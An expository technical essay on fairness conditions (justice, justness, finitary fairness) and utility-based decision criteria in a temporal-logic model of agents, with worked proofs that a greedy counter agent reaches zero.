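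In Cunha and Barros's language, the control variable π distinguishes an idle step from an action that leaves x unchanged. Suppose that the designer adds a third branch, x := x, to the counter agent's loop. Choosing it at x = 5 takes the agent from π = 1 to π = 0, which an idle step cannot do. An agent that always chooses this branch alternates between the two locations forever. Its execution is just and visibly different from one that idles. Two diligent transitions with the same effect would still look alike, but this does not matter for a single agent, because justice only requires some diligent step. *Appraising fairness in languages for distributed programming* (Apt, Francez and Katz, 1988) also relies on control locations. In its model of communicating processes, one can work out each action by comparing successive control points.

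A model without locations needs another way to distinguish diligent transitions from the idle transition. One extra bit is enough if every diligent transition flips it and the idle transition leaves it unchanged. Van Glabbeek and Höfner describe a more general construction, which makes a copy of each state for every transition that leads into it, so that each copy records which transition led to it. The idle transition needs copies too, so it no longer leaves the state entirely unchanged.

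### Feasibility and time limits

A fairness condition is an assumption about how a scheduler, or whatever else runs the program, resolves the choices that the model leaves open. Some conditions are impossible to meet. Apt and colleagues give the example of a rule that all choices possible infinitely often must occur equally often. Their program starts with x = 1 and adds 1 to x in each round, through either of two branches. One branch is always possible, and the other is possible only when x is divisible by 3. Both are possible infinitely often, but the restricted branch can account for at most a third of the rounds, so no execution satisfies the rule.

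They therefore require a fairness condition to be feasible, which means that every finite initial part of an execution can be continued to a fair execution. It isn't enough that some fair execution exists, because a scheduler has no information about the rest of the run and must never reach a point from which no fair continuation is possible. Justice is feasible for the agents considered here. After any finite number of steps, the agent can take an enabled diligent transition whenever there is one and idle otherwise. From then on it never idles while it can act, so the whole execution is just. Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove feasibility for justice and compassion in general, provided that each state enables at most countably many of the transitions, or groups of transitions, to which the condition applies.

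If the justice condition is feasible, a safety property holds for all just executions exactly when it holds for all executions. An execution that violates a safety property does so after finitely many steps, and some just execution begins with the same steps and so violates it too. Justice therefore matters only for liveness properties. Selecting the preferred executions, by contrast, can make new safety properties true. For example, no preferred execution of the counter agent starts by raising x from 3 to 4.

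A more practical objection is that justice sets no time limit. The counter agent may idle for a million steps before its first move and for a billion before its second. Alur and Henzinger (1998), in *Finitary Fairness*, argue that the standard condition is needlessly weak. Their finitary version requires each execution to have some bound k, not known in advance, such that no enabled transition is passed over more than k consecutive times. For example, two processes, l and r, might run in the order l r l l r l l l r and so on, with the runs of l growing for ever. This schedule is fair because both processes move infinitely often, but no k limits how long r waits. According to Alur and Henzinger, no deterministic scheduler with finitely many states could produce it, because every fair scheduler of that kind has a bound.

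Under ordinary fairness, processes that run at unrelated speeds are not guaranteed to reach agreement if one of them fails. Alur and Henzinger show that they are under the stronger assumption, finitary fairness. Finitary fairness also simplifies termination proofs for programs with infinitely many states. For finite-state programs such as the counter agent, however, Alur and Henzinger prove that exactly the same temporal formulas hold under either assumption, so Cunha and Barros lose nothing by keeping ordinary justice.

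Finitary fairness does not provide a deadline either. If the agent never idles more than k steps in a row while it can act, and always moves x towards 0, then x goes from 10 to 0 within 20(k + 1) steps. But k is unknown and may differ from one execution to the next. A designer who needs x to reach 0 within a minute has to put a known bound in the model.

### Is fairness a warranted assumption?

Van Glabbeek and Höfner raise the different objection that fairness assumptions are often false of the system in question. In one example, Bob keeps phoning Alice, who can always either answer or do something else, such as eat an apple. Under every fairness notion in their survey of the literature, Alice eventually answers, but in reality she may not want to talk to him. In *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2019), van Glabbeek adds the case of Bart, who is waiting at a crowded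 bar. The staff could serve him at any time, but they may always serve somebody else. Van Glabbeek considers fairness assumptions unwarranted by default but accepts them in special cases, such as a protocol that resends lost messages, where nobody could prove anything without assuming that some message gets through.

The usual defence of fairness appeals to probability. Tripakis calls fairness "poor man's probability". If a channel loses each message with probability one in a million, the chance that it loses every attempt forever is zero, and fairness lets us rule out that outcome without knowing the exact probability of loss. Van Glabbeek replies that the chance of success may shrink from one attempt to the next. If it were 1/4, then 1/8, then 1/16 and so on, the chance of ever succeeding would be at most 1/2. A referee objected that a model which returns to the same state should offer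 the same chances each time. Van Glabbeek answers that the choice may depend on something in the environment that the model leaves out. This seems right for an agent whose designer doesn't know how it will choose, but less convincing for a channel with well-measured losses.

Van Glabbeek and Höfner propose an alternative called justness. It requires that once a transition is enabled, at least one of the components involved in it eventually takes part in some transition, though not necessarily that one. Two of van Glabbeek's programs show how this differs from justice. In P, one process sets x to 1 while a separate process adds 1 to y forever. In Q, a single process repeatedly chooses between adding 1 to y and, if x is still 0, setting x to 1. Both programs have the same transition system, a loop that raises y with an exit that sets x. Justice guarantees that x becomes 1 in both, because the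 exit stays enabled until it occurs. Justness guarantees this only in P, where nothing interferes with the process that sets x. In Q, the single process can satisfy justness by raising y forever.

Whether justice and justness coincide depends on what "continuously enabled" means. *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems (A Research Agenda)* (2017) notes that they do if a conflicting step counts as interrupting a transition's enabledness, even when the transition is enabled again straight afterwards. Most work on temporal logic looks only at the states before and after the step, in which case the two conditions differ.

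This objection applies only in part to Cunha and Barros. With one agent there is only one component, and every diligent step involves it. Justness therefore requires that whenever the agent can act, it eventually takes some diligent step, and their justice condition amounts to the same requirement. The two conditions also agree on program Q. In Cunha and Barros's language, Q would be a loop with a choice inside it, and setting x to 1 would be disabled at each loop test. An execution that raises y for ever would then be just, as van Glabbeek thinks it should be. This agreement depends on the separate loop test. If a designer merged the test and the choice into one location, justice would require the agent to set x to 1, whatever its preferences, while justness would still allow the execution that raises y for ever.

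With several agents, the two conditions can differ even in Cunha and Barros's language, so the designer has to choose between them. Van Glabbeek recommends assuming justness everywhere and adding fairness only for particular choices where there is reason to expect it. Methods for working with justness now exist. *Progress, Justness and Fairness in Modal μ-Calculus Formulae* (2024) covers it alongside weak and strong fairness in a logic for model checking. *Just Verification of Mutual Exclusion Algorithms* (2025) applies it to programs that protect critical sections, and allows a process to stay outside its critical section forever.

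Even the modest requirement that an agent eventually act can conflict with its preferences. Suppose the counter agent's loop condition is "true", so that the loop never ends. When x reaches 0, the agent's utility is at its maximum, and both of its options would lower it. The agent would do best to idle forever, but justice excludes that execution before the decision criterion can select it, so the agent has to step away from 0 and come back repeatedly. A designer who wants it to stay at 0 must provide a diligent way of doing so, either by letting the loop end, as the original program does, or by adding the branch x := x.

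## Utility: choosing among the fair executions

Cunha and Barros apply justice before preference. They define the preferred executions as the members of ρ(u, Ω), where Ω is the set of all just executions. The order matters because the decision criterion ρ must select only from the set it is given, and must select at least one execution unless that set is empty.

The reverse order would break the second rule. Suppose the counter agent with an endless loop starts at x = 0, looks one step ahead and can choose to idle. Inside the loop, idling keeps its utility at 0, while raising or lowering x gives −1. The best executions would therefore all end up idling forever, and removing the unjust ones afterwards would leave none.

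### Three criteria

The criterion look-at-end ranks executions by their final utility. It applies only if the utility of every execution being compared eventually stays constant, which a program that never terminates may not ensure. The counter agent's just executions include the endless walk between 1 and 2, whose utility alternates between −1 and −2, so strictly speaking look-at-end cannot rank them. A designer could extend the criterion by placing executions without a final utility below all the others. The agent would then always reach 0, because x can stop changing only at that value. But it might take a million steps to get there, since every execution that terminates has the same final utility.

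The look-ahead n criterion uses the utility n steps after each decision. It applies to every program, and with n = 1 it gives a greedy agent, like the original counter agent.

The third criterion, discounted, adds up all future changes in utility and multiplies a change that occurs t steps ahead by gᵗ, where g is a discount factor between 0 and 1. For an execution s₀, s₁, s₂, … the total is

```
D = Σ(t≥0) gᵗ · (u(sₜ₊₁) − u(sₜ))
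  = Σ(t≥1) gᵗ⁻¹ · u(sₜ) − Σ(t≥0) gᵗ · u(sₜ)
  = Σ(t≥1) (gᵗ⁻¹ − gᵗ) · u(sₜ) − u(s₀)
  = (1/g − 1) · Σ(t≥1) gᵗ · u(sₜ) − u(s₀)
```

The second line splits the sum in two, which is valid because a system with finitely many states has bounded utilities and both parts converge. The third line collects the terms for each state. Every state after the first appears once as the result of a change and once as the start of the next.

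In the last line, the weights (1/g − 1)gᵗ add up to 1, so D is a weighted average of all future utilities, minus the present utility. With g = 0.9, the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. For small g, nearly all the weight is on the next state, and the agent is almost greedy. As g approaches 1, the average approaches the final utility, if there is one.

The three branches from the introduction, which no simple sum could rank, show how much the choice among executions depends on the criterion. Each column gives the utilities of future states. For the discounted criterion, the entries are the weighted averages of these utilities. They leave out the present utility because it is the same for all three branches.

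| Criterion | 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 0, 5, 5, … | 0, 3, 0, 3, … |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| look-at-end | 1 | **5** | undefined |
| look-ahead 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| look-ahead 2 | 1 | 0 | **3** |
| look-ahead 3 | 1 | **5** | 0 |
| discounted, g = 0.4 | **1** | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| discounted, g = 0.9 | 1 | **4.05** | 1.42 |

Under discounting, the choice changes from the first branch to the second at g = 1/√5, about 0.45, and the third branch is never chosen. Cunha and Barros concede that a designer will find it harder to pick a criterion and its parameter than to write the utility function.

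Looking further ahead can make an agent perform worse. Suppose that at each decision the counter agent considers the best utility it could have five steps later, and that it is inside the loop with x = 1. If it lowers x, it terminates with utility 0. If it raises x to 2, it can still reach 0 in five steps: "raise, test, lower, test, lower". The two options tie, so the agent may raise x. At 2 it has to lower x, which brings it back to the same tie. It can therefore alternate between 1 and 2 forever, even though it always has a plan that would reach 0 in time.

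A discounting agent does not have this problem. D from s₀ equals u(s₁) − u(s₀) plus g times D from s₁, so an execution that is best from the start remains best from every later state, and delaying a gain always lowers its discounted value. This depends on weights of the form gᵗ. With weights such as 1/(t + 1), an agent may want to abandon its plan halfway through, although only the time has changed.

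Look-at-end and discounting should compare only executions with the same initial state, because the agent does not choose where it starts. An agent that goes straight from x to 0 has D = g + g³ + … with |x| terms, which is largest when x is 10 or −10. If ρ ranked all the counter agent's executions together, it would keep only executions from those two starting points and discard those from the other 19. Ranking by discounted utility instead of discounted changes would keep only executions that start at x = 0.

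### Why idle steps must not count

Suppose an agent owes a payment. Its state has utility 1 before it pays and 0 afterwards, and paying is its only diligent transition. If it idles for n steps and then pays, its utility changes once, by −1, with weight gⁿ, so D = −gⁿ. For g = 0.9, D is −1 if the agent pays at once, about −0.35 after 10 idle steps and about −0.005 after 50.

A longer delay is always better than a shorter one, and D can get as close to 0 as one likes. But D reaches 0 only if the agent idles forever, and that execution is unjust because justice requires the agent to pay eventually. So no just execution is the best, and a criterion that selects the best one would select nothing.

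Nakagawa and Hasuo (2014), in *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting*, found the same gap in a temporal logic whose formulas have values between 0 and 1. In their example, an event can happen at most once, and the later it happens, the closer the formula's value gets to 1. If it never happens, the value is 0, the worst possible, so no execution attains 1. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) calls such cases procrastination paradoxes. In one of its examples, an agent can pay a fixed fee at every step to double a store of utility. If the agent believes it has unlimited time, it pays the fee forever and never uses the store.

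Cunha and Barros avoid the problem by leaving idle steps out of the comparison. For ranking, an execution may repeat a state only at the end, when the agent has nothing left to do. Inserting idle steps into either of two executions doesn't change which one is preferred. All versions of the payment example then reduce to the same sequence, with D = −1, and all are preferred. The agent may still idle for any finite time before it pays, but it gains nothing by doing so.

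With idle steps out of the way, a system with finitely many states always has a best execution from each initial state under the discounted criterion. One can show this with a limit argument like the one that *The Impatient May Use Limited Optimism to Minimize Regret* (2018) applies to games with discounted payoffs:

1. Take a sequence of executions whose values of D approach the upper bound.
2. Each state has finitely many successors, so some of these executions agree on longer and longer initial parts. Those parts define a limit execution.
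3. Two executions that agree up to position N differ in D by at most gᴺ times the range of the utility function. The limit execution therefore attains the bound.
4. In each execution of the sequence, the agent takes a diligent step whenever it can. The same is true of the limit, so the limit is just.

If idle steps count, step 4 fails. The limit of "idle for n steps, then pay" is "idle for ever", which is not just.

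This argument covers the full set of just executions, which is the only set ρ ever receives. However, the definition requires ρ to select something from every non-empty set, which the discounted criterion cannot do. For example, a set might contain executions in which the agent waits for one round, two rounds, three rounds and so on, but not the one in which it waits for ever.

The drawback of this remedy is that an agent that would do best by doing nothing needs an explicit waiting action, as the counter agent with an endless loop did. If the designer gives the paying agent a loop with a waiting branch, it waits forever with D = 0, and this just execution is the best one available.

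A designer who wants to keep the waiting branch but still have the debt paid might add compassion, which requires the agent to pay if it can do so infinitely often. The original problem then returns, because the agent again does better with every extra round of waiting but must not wait for ever. *Optimal Repair For Omega-regular Properties* (2022) gives a similar example, in which the cost is lowest if a run stays in one state permanently, but the specification requires a visit to another. Looping in the first state for long enough brings the cost arbitrarily close to the minimum, but no permitted run attains it.

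Others accept this and settle for nearly optimal behaviour. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) gives priority to a condition that something happen infinitely often, and maximises discounted reward only among the strategies that best meet it. The agent can follow the most rewarding strategy until later rewards hardly matter, then switch to one that meets the condition. Nakagawa and Hasuo let the user set a margin ε and search for an execution within ε of the upper bound. A criterion that selected all executions within the margin would satisfy both rules for ρ for any set, as long as utilities are bounded, but it would favour delay. With g = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the original paying agent, if its idle steps counted, would have to idle for at least 44 steps before paying. Cunha and Barros's remedy suits verification better because it lets the designer decide whether the agent may wait.

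### Testing the preference relation

For look-ahead, Cunha and Barros also write out the comparison as a formula. After removing idle steps, they call an execution s₀, s₁, … preferred to t₀, t₁, … under look-ahead n if, for all positions j and k,

sⱼ = tₖ implies u(sⱼ₊ₙ) > u(tₖ₊ₙ).

One execution is preferred to another if, wherever the two pass through the same state, the first has the higher utility n steps later. The criterion selects each execution to which no execution in the set, including itself, is preferred. The counter agent is described as lowering x when it is positive and raising it otherwise, so for n = 1 the criterion should select the greedy executions.

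It does not. The following test and repair are original analysis, not taken from Cunha and Barros. Reading the inequality as ≥ does not improve the result.

| Executions compared | Selected with > | Selected with ≥ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all just executions of the counter agent | none | none |
| only those with the same initial state | all | none |

The first row is empty because the relation holds automatically between executions that have no state in common. The counter agent's loop ends at 0, so x never changes sign. An execution that starts at 3 therefore shares no state with one that alternates between −4 and −5, and the formula makes each preferred to the other. Every execution of the counter agent is eliminated in this way by one on the other side of 0.

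Comparing only executions with the same start removes these rivals but exposes another problem. Two executions that start at x = 3 share their first state, and the only diligent step from there is to enter the loop, which leaves x at 3. Their next utilities are therefore equal, and the strict inequality fails at the first step. No execution is preferred to any other, so the criterion selects all of them, including the one that moves between 3 and 4 forever. If ≥ replaces the strict inequality, a greedy execution is preferred to every execution with the same start, including itself, so the criterion selects nothing.

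A small change repairs the relation for n = 1. Call the first execution preferred to the second if both of these conditions hold:

- After every state that they share, the first has at least as high a utility as the second: sⱼ = tₖ implies u(sⱼ₊₁) ≥ u(tₖ₊₁).
- After at least one shared state, it has a strictly higher one: for some j and k, sⱼ = tₖ and u(sⱼ₊₁) > u(tₖ₊₁).

The second condition requires a shared state, so executions with no states in common no longer eliminate each other. It also means that an execution cannot be preferred to itself if it always makes the same choice in the same state.

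The repaired criterion selects exactly the greedy executions, those in which every step leads to a state with the highest utility available. The proof has two halves:

- Suppose that some execution is preferred to a greedy one. Then after some shared state it reaches a higher utility than the greedy execution does. But the greedy execution already takes the best available step from that state, so this is impossible, and the criterion selects every greedy execution.
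- Suppose that an execution is not greedy, and let k be the first position at which it takes an inferior step. Follow it up to position k and take only greedy steps from there on. The new execution is greedy throughout, so it does at least as well after every shared state, and it does strictly better after position k. It is therefore preferred to the original, and the criterion rejects the original.

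The new execution is also just, because the agent never idles in it while it can act. The counter agent never faces a tie, so each of the 21 initial states has exactly one preferred execution, apart from variants with idle steps.

The repaired relation is not transitive, because the first and last executions in a chain may have no state in common, but the proof does not need transitivity. The proof requires n = 1 because, with a longer look-ahead, the utilities n steps after two neighbouring positions depend partly on the same choices, so it may be impossible for one execution to be best after both.

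A longer look-ahead also makes the formula differ from the verbal description, in which n is the depth of the decision tree that the agent considers at each choice. In the five-step example, the agent kept raising x from 1 to 2 because it could still have reached 0 in time. The formula uses the utility that an execution actually has five steps later, which is −2 after each of those decisions. With the same repair, it therefore rules out the endless walk between 1 and 2 in favour of going straight to 0. A designer who wants n above 1 has to choose which rule the agent follows.

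### Grading executions in the formula itself

Cunha and Barros keep preferences separate from the temporal formulas that they want to prove. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, in *Formalizing and Reasoning about Quality* (2013), instead put the grading into the formula. In their logic, LTL[F], a formula has a satisfaction value between 0 and 1 on each execution. F is a set of functions that the designer chooses for combining such values. If F contains only 1 − x for "not", the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", LTL[F] is ordinary linear temporal logic. Other functions express degrees of success. Write a ⊕ b for the weighted average ¾a + ¼b and consider the formula

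□(request → (grant ⊕ ○grant)).

The formula's value is 1 if every request gets an immediate grant that lasts two steps. It is ¾ if the grants are immediate but last only one step, and ¼ if they arrive one step late. A system's value is that of its worst execution, because the logic measures what the system guarantees.

An LTL[F] formula of length n has at most 2^n possible values, so any non-empty set of executions contains one with the highest value. Unlike discounting, a decision criterion that selected the executions with the highest value would satisfy both rules for ρ on every set. Almagor and colleagues also prove that for any threshold there is an ordinary temporal formula, at most exponentially longer, that is true exactly when the value reaches the threshold. The preferred executions would then be those that satisfy an ordinary formula, so existing verification tools could handle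 them.

An LTL[F] formula assigns a value to an execution without regard to the alternatives. The counter agent's greedy choices are good only compared with its other options. A designer could write a formula that gives the value 1 to executions in which x always moves towards 0, but would have to work out the right moves first. With a utility function, the designer can leave that work to the agent, or to the procedure that solves for its best actions.

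LTL[F] cannot express discounting, which needs infinitely many values. *Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) adds it with new temporal operators. A discounted "eventually p" has the value η(i), where i is the first position at which p holds and η is a function that decreases towards 0, such as gⁱ. The value is higher the sooner p first holds, but later occurrences of p don't add to it. If p holds at positions 3 and 5, the value is g³, whereas a discounted sum would be g³ + g⁵. *Formally Reasoning About Quality* (2016) covers both extensions, and calls the kind of grading in LTL[F] propositional quality and the discounted kind temporal quality.

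Whether a system's value reaches a given threshold is still decidable with discounting, because beyond some point the future is discounted too heavily to affect the answer. Almagor and colleagues show that for discounting by gⁱ, this problem's complexity class is no higher than that of checking ordinary temporal logic. Adding an operator that averages two values makes this problem and some others undecidable. This seriously limits anyone who wants to trade one goal off against another, as utility functions commonly do. Nakagawa and Hasuo's search for a nearly optimal execution still works with averages, so it is the more useful result for an agent that has to choose.

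Later work extends these ideas to several agents. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023) adds discounting to a logic with quantifiers over strategies. Guelev's *On Qualitative Preference in Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Strategy Contexts* (2025) is closer to Cunha and Barros because it adds a preference relation between executions to the language itself. Guelev shows how to eliminate this relation by translation if the preferences sort all executions into finitely many classes of equally good ones. Final utility meets that condition in a system with finitely many states, if executions without a final utility form one further class. Discounted sums generally do not, since they can take infinitely many values.

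## Proving temporal properties of an agent

The claim that x reaches 0 in every preferred execution covers infinitely many executions, each infinitely long. A proof rule reduces it to a few statements about single steps that can be checked with ordinary arithmetic.

The preferred executions of the counter agent are the greedy ones, in which x always moves towards 0. To get an ordinary program with these executions, Cunha and Barros change the guards on the two branches, using a computation that the next section explains. The restricted agent may raise x only when x ≤ 0 and lower it only when x ≥ 0:

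| Transition | Relation |
| --- | --- |
| τ₃, raise x | π = 1 ∧ x ≤ 0 ∧ π′ = 0 ∧ x′ = x + 1 |
| τ₄, lower x | π = 1 ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ π′ = 0 ∧ x′ = x − 1 |

The other transitions stay the same: τ₁ enters the loop when x ≠ 0, τ₂ leaves it when x = 0, and τI idles. The new guards overlap at x = 0, where the agent could take either branch and move away from its target. The agent should therefore never be inside the loop with x = 0.

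### The invariance rule

Write {p} τ {q} for "every τ step from a state where p is true leads to a state where q is true", and {p} T {q} if this holds for every transition in T. To check {p} τ {q}, one proves that p and the transition relation of τ together imply q′, which is q with a prime on every variable. Manna and Pnueli's rule for proving □q requires an assertion φ, a formula about single states, that meets three conditions:

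- I1. Θ → φ: φ is true in every initial state.
- I2. φ → q: φ implies the desired property.
- I3. {φ} T {φ}: every transition preserves φ.

The formula φ is true at the first position of any execution, by I1, and if it is true at one position, it is true at the next, by I3. It is therefore true at every position, and so is q, by I2. This argument does not use the justice conditions.

For the counter agent, the claim is □(π = 1 → x ≠ 0), and φ can be the formula π = 1 → x ≠ 0 itself. I1 holds because π = 0 in every initial state, which makes the formula true whatever x is. I2 is trivial. I3 takes one check for each of the five transitions:

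- τ₁ leads to π = 1, but it requires x ≠ 0 and leaves x unchanged.
- τ₂ leads to π = 2, and τ₃ and τ₄ lead to π = 0, so the formula is true after each of them.
- τI changes nothing, so the formula stays true if it was true before.

None of these checks depends on the new guards, so the invariant also holds for the underlying program. The check of τ₁ requires the conjunct x′ = x, so I3 would fail for the version Cunha and Barros print, which omits it.

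A property can be true in every reachable state without being preserved by every transition. Suppose the agent starts at x = 5 and the designer wants to prove □(x ≥ 0). τ₄ does not preserve x ≥ 0, because its guard lets it lower x from 0 to −1. No execution contains that step, but I3 covers every state that satisfies φ, reachable or not. The designer can instead use a stronger assertion, x ≥ 0 ∧ (π = 1 → x ≠ 0). Whenever τ₄ is enabled in a state that satisfies this assertion, x is at least 1, so x is at least 0 afterwards. *Adequate Proof Principles for Invariance and Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* (Manna and Pnueli, 1984) adds a rule that lets later proofs assume any invariant already proved, which saves repeating it in each new φ.

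The semaphore program from the discussion of compassion also needs a stronger assertion. A state with one process in its critical section and y = 1 satisfies mutual exclusion, but the other process can then enter and violate it. It is enough to assert that y ≥ 0 and that y plus the number of processes holding the semaphore equals 1. Finding such an assertion usually takes some thought, though checking it is routine.

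### One helpful transition

A response property □(p → ◇q) needs justice, because otherwise the agent could idle for ever before q. The simplest rule relies on one helpful transition τ, a just transition that brings about q when it occurs. An assertion φ describes the states in which the agent is still waiting for that to happen:

- R1. p → (q ∨ φ): when p is true, either q is true already or the wait begins.
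- R2. {φ} T {q ∨ φ}: every transition either brings about q or continues the wait.
- R3. {φ} τ {q}: the helpful transition brings about q.
- R4. φ → (q ∨ enabled(τ)): the helpful transition is enabled throughout the wait.

Suppose that p is true at some position and q is false from there on. By R1 and R2, φ is true at every position from there on, and by R4, τ is always enabled. Justice then requires τ to occur, and by R3 its occurrence makes q true, which contradicts the assumption that q stays false.

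One can use this rule to prove that the restricted agent always returns from the loop body to the test, □(π = 1 → ◇(π = 0)). For x > 0, p and φ are both π = 1 ∧ x > 0, and the helpful transition is τ₄. For x < 0, p and φ are both π = 1 ∧ x < 0, and the helpful transition is τ₃. The invariant excludes x = 0, so the two cases prove the property.

If the helpful transition τ is compassionate, it no longer has to be enabled throughout the wait, as long as the wait always leads to q or to a state where τ is enabled. This condition is itself a response property, and Manna and Pnueli avoid circularity by proving it for a smaller system without τ. τ can be removed because, while it is disabled, only the other transitions can enable it. In one of their 1984 examples, a producer waits for a free slot in a buffer, and the proof shows that the consumer, running without the producer, eventually frees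 one.

### Ranking functions

In *Volume III Progress*, a lecture on the draft third volume of his work with Pnueli, Manna (2008) remarks that very few properties rely on just one helpful transition. If the number of steps to the goal is fixed, one can chain several applications of the rule. For the counter agent, the chain would need one assertion for each distance from 0 at the loop test and one for each nonzero value of x in the body. That makes thirty assertions, and the chain would need thirty million if the range ended at ten million.

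A ranking function replaces the list with a formula for the distance to the goal. It maps each state to a rank in a well-founded order, one with no infinite descending sequence. The natural numbers are well-founded in their usual order, but the integers are not, because the sequence −1, −2, −3 and so on descends forever. Comparing integers only by their absolute values makes them well-founded. The rational numbers between 0 and 1 are not well-founded in their usual order, because the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on also descends forever.

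When an agent's utilities are real numbers, showing that its utility keeps getting closer to the maximum does not prove that the agent reaches its goal. The agent may halve the remaining distance with every step and never reach the maximum. This cannot happen with finitely many states, because then there are only finitely many utilities.

If every step lowered the rank, no execution could go on forever without reaching the goal. But an idle step cannot lower it, because it leaves the state unchanged. The rule therefore has to allow steps that don't lower the rank and use justice to limit them.

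### The 1981 method

Lehmann and colleagues had solved this problem for programs with several processes. Their example computes the greatest common divisor of two positive integers, y₁ and y₂. Process 1 subtracts y₂ from y₁ when y₁ is larger and does nothing when it is smaller. Process 2 does the same with the roles exchanged, and both stop when the numbers are equal. From (12, 8), process 1 moves to (4, 8), and process 2 then moves to (4, 4), giving the answer 4. But if process 2 moves at (12, 8), nothing changes, and it could repeat that move forever.

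Their method for proving that every just execution terminates requires a ranking function and, for each process i, an assertion Qᵢ that describes when that process is helpful. It has five conditions:

- J1. In every initial state, at least one process is helpful.
- J2. After every step from a state with a helpful process, some process is again helpful and the rank is no higher than before.
- J3. If a step leaves the rank unchanged, every process that was helpful before it is still helpful after it.
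- J4. A step by a helpful process lowers the rank.
- J5. A helpful process is enabled unless the program has terminated.

For the divisor program, the rank is y₁ + y₂. Process 1 is helpful when y₁ ≥ y₂, and process 2 is helpful when y₁ < y₂. A subtraction lowers the rank because both numbers are positive. Any other step doesn't change either number, so the rank and the helpful process stay the same. Both processes are enabled until the numbers are equal. In the run from (12, 8), the rank falls from 20 to 12 and then to 8.

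The method works because its conditions make every infinite execution unjust. The rank can fall only finitely often, so it is constant from some position on. By J3, the same process is helpful from then on, and by J5 it is always enabled. By J4, a move by that process would lower the rank, so it never moves. Without J3, two processes could keep alternating as the helpful one, each enabled only while helpful, and justice would not force either to move.

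This 1981 model has no idle transition, and its executions may end. If the restricted counter agent were treated as a single process in this model, it would terminate without any fairness assumption, because each step brings it closer to the end. Cunha and Barros's model needs justice only because their agent can always idle.

### The response rule with a ranking function

The corresponding rule for temporal logic proves □(p → ◇q) and works with individual transitions instead of whole processes. In a slightly simplified form of the version that Manna presents, it requires a ranking function and assertions φ₁, …, φₘ, each with its own helpful transition τᵢ, which must be just:

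- W1. p → (q ∨ φ₁ ∨ … ∨ φₘ): when p is true, so is q or one of the assertions.
- W2. From a state that satisfies φᵢ, every transition leads to q, to some φⱼ with a lower rank, or back to φᵢ with the same rank.
- W3. From a state that satisfies φᵢ, the helpful transition τᵢ leads to q or to some φⱼ with a lower rank.
- W4. φᵢ → enabled(τᵢ): the helpful transition is enabled.

W2 lets the rank stay the same to allow for idle steps and, in larger systems, steps by other processes. Such a step must preserve φᵢ so that the same transition remains helpful and enabled. Justice then ensures that this transition eventually occurs, and by W3 the rank falls or q becomes true. Because the order is well-founded, the rank can fall only finitely often before q becomes true.

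### Proving that x reaches 0

Cunha and Barros remark that the greedy choice helps the counter agent's loop to terminate, but they do not prove it. The following proof is original analysis based on Manna's rule. Let p be π = 0, which is true at the start of every execution, and let q be x = 0. Three assertions cover the states in between:

- φ₁ is π = 0 ∧ x ≠ 0. The helpful transition is τ₁, which enters the loop, and the rank is 2|x| + 1.
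- φ₂ is π = 1 ∧ x > 0. The helpful transition is τ₄, which lowers x, and the rank is 2|x|.
- φ₃ is π = 1 ∧ x < 0. The helpful transition is τ₃, which raises x, and the rank is 2|x|.

The four premises hold for these reasons:

- W1: At the loop test, either x = 0 and the agent has reached its goal, or φ₁ is true.
- W2: In each of the three cases, the helpful transition is the only diligent transition enabled. The only other possible step is an idle one, which preserves the assertion and the rank.
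- W3: τ₁ leaves x unchanged and leads to φ₂ or φ₃, depending on the sign of x, so the rank falls from 2|x| + 1 to 2|x|. τ₃ and τ₄ reduce |x| by 1 and lead back to the test, where the rank is 2(|x| − 1) + 1 = 2|x| − 1. There the agent satisfies φ₁ or has reached x = 0.
- W4: The guards of τ₁, τ₃ and τ₄ are true whenever φ₁, φ₃ and φ₂ are, respectively.

Every just execution of the restricted agent therefore satisfies ◇(x = 0). The factor 2 in the rank reflects the two steps, a test and an assignment, that each change of x takes. From x = 5, the rank falls from 11 to 1 in ten diligent steps, however many idle steps come between them:

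| Diligent steps so far | π | x | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent leaves the loop on an eleventh diligent step. If the rank at π = 2 is 0, the rank always equals the number of diligent steps left before termination. We can also use the same ranks to prove that the agent terminates if we add the assertion π = 0 ∧ x = 0, with τ₂ as its helpful transition.

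φ₂ and φ₃ include the earlier invariant, so they exclude x = 0. If the agent could be inside the loop with x = 0, its rank there would be 0, and either branch would raise the rank to 3.

Manna and Pnueli's 1984 version of the rule has the stronger conclusion that one of the assertions remains true until q becomes true. If the agent starts with x > 0, the proof needs only φ₂ and the part of φ₁ with x > 0, and it yields (x > 0) U (x = 0). The agent therefore reaches 0 without first crossing to the negative side.

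The same ranks appear in INC, an example program from Manna's lecture. One process adds inc to y while y > 0. The other sets inc, which starts at 1, first to 0 and then to −1. Until the second process finishes, the rank cannot depend on y, because y may grow or stay the same for any number of rounds. Manna uses pairs of numbers as ranks and compares them by the first component, then by the second if the first components are equal. The rank is (1, 3) before the second process moves and (1, 2) after its first assignment. Once inc is −1, the rank is (0, 2y + 1) at the loop test and (0, 2y) in the body. The second process takes the helpful steps at first, and the loop takes them afterwards.

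### Removing one ingredient at a time

Removing parts of the model one at a time shows which of them the proof needs.

Without justice, the agent may idle forever at x = 5, with the rank stuck at 11. The formulas in W1 to W4 are all still true, but the requirement that each helpful transition be just is not met, so τ₁ may never occur.

Without the utility function, the agent has its original guards and may alternate x between 1 and 2. Lowering x is still possible and still lowers the rank, so W3 and W4 hold. W2 fails because the agent can now raise x from 1 to 2 when π = 1, which raises the rank from 2 to 5. Over the full cycle, the rank goes from 3 to 2, 5, 4 and back to 3. No other ranking function would work, because the rule is sound and the property is false.

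With the utility |x| instead of −|x|, the greedy agent at x = 3 can only raise x, so τ₄ is disabled and W4 fails for φ₂. Choosing τ₃ as the helpful transition would satisfy W4 but violate W3, because τ₃ now raises the rank.

The decision criterion is as necessary as the utility function. As the comparison of criteria showed, an agent with the right utility function may still raise x from 1 to 2 if it considers the best utility it could have five steps later. W2 then fails, just as it does without a utility function.

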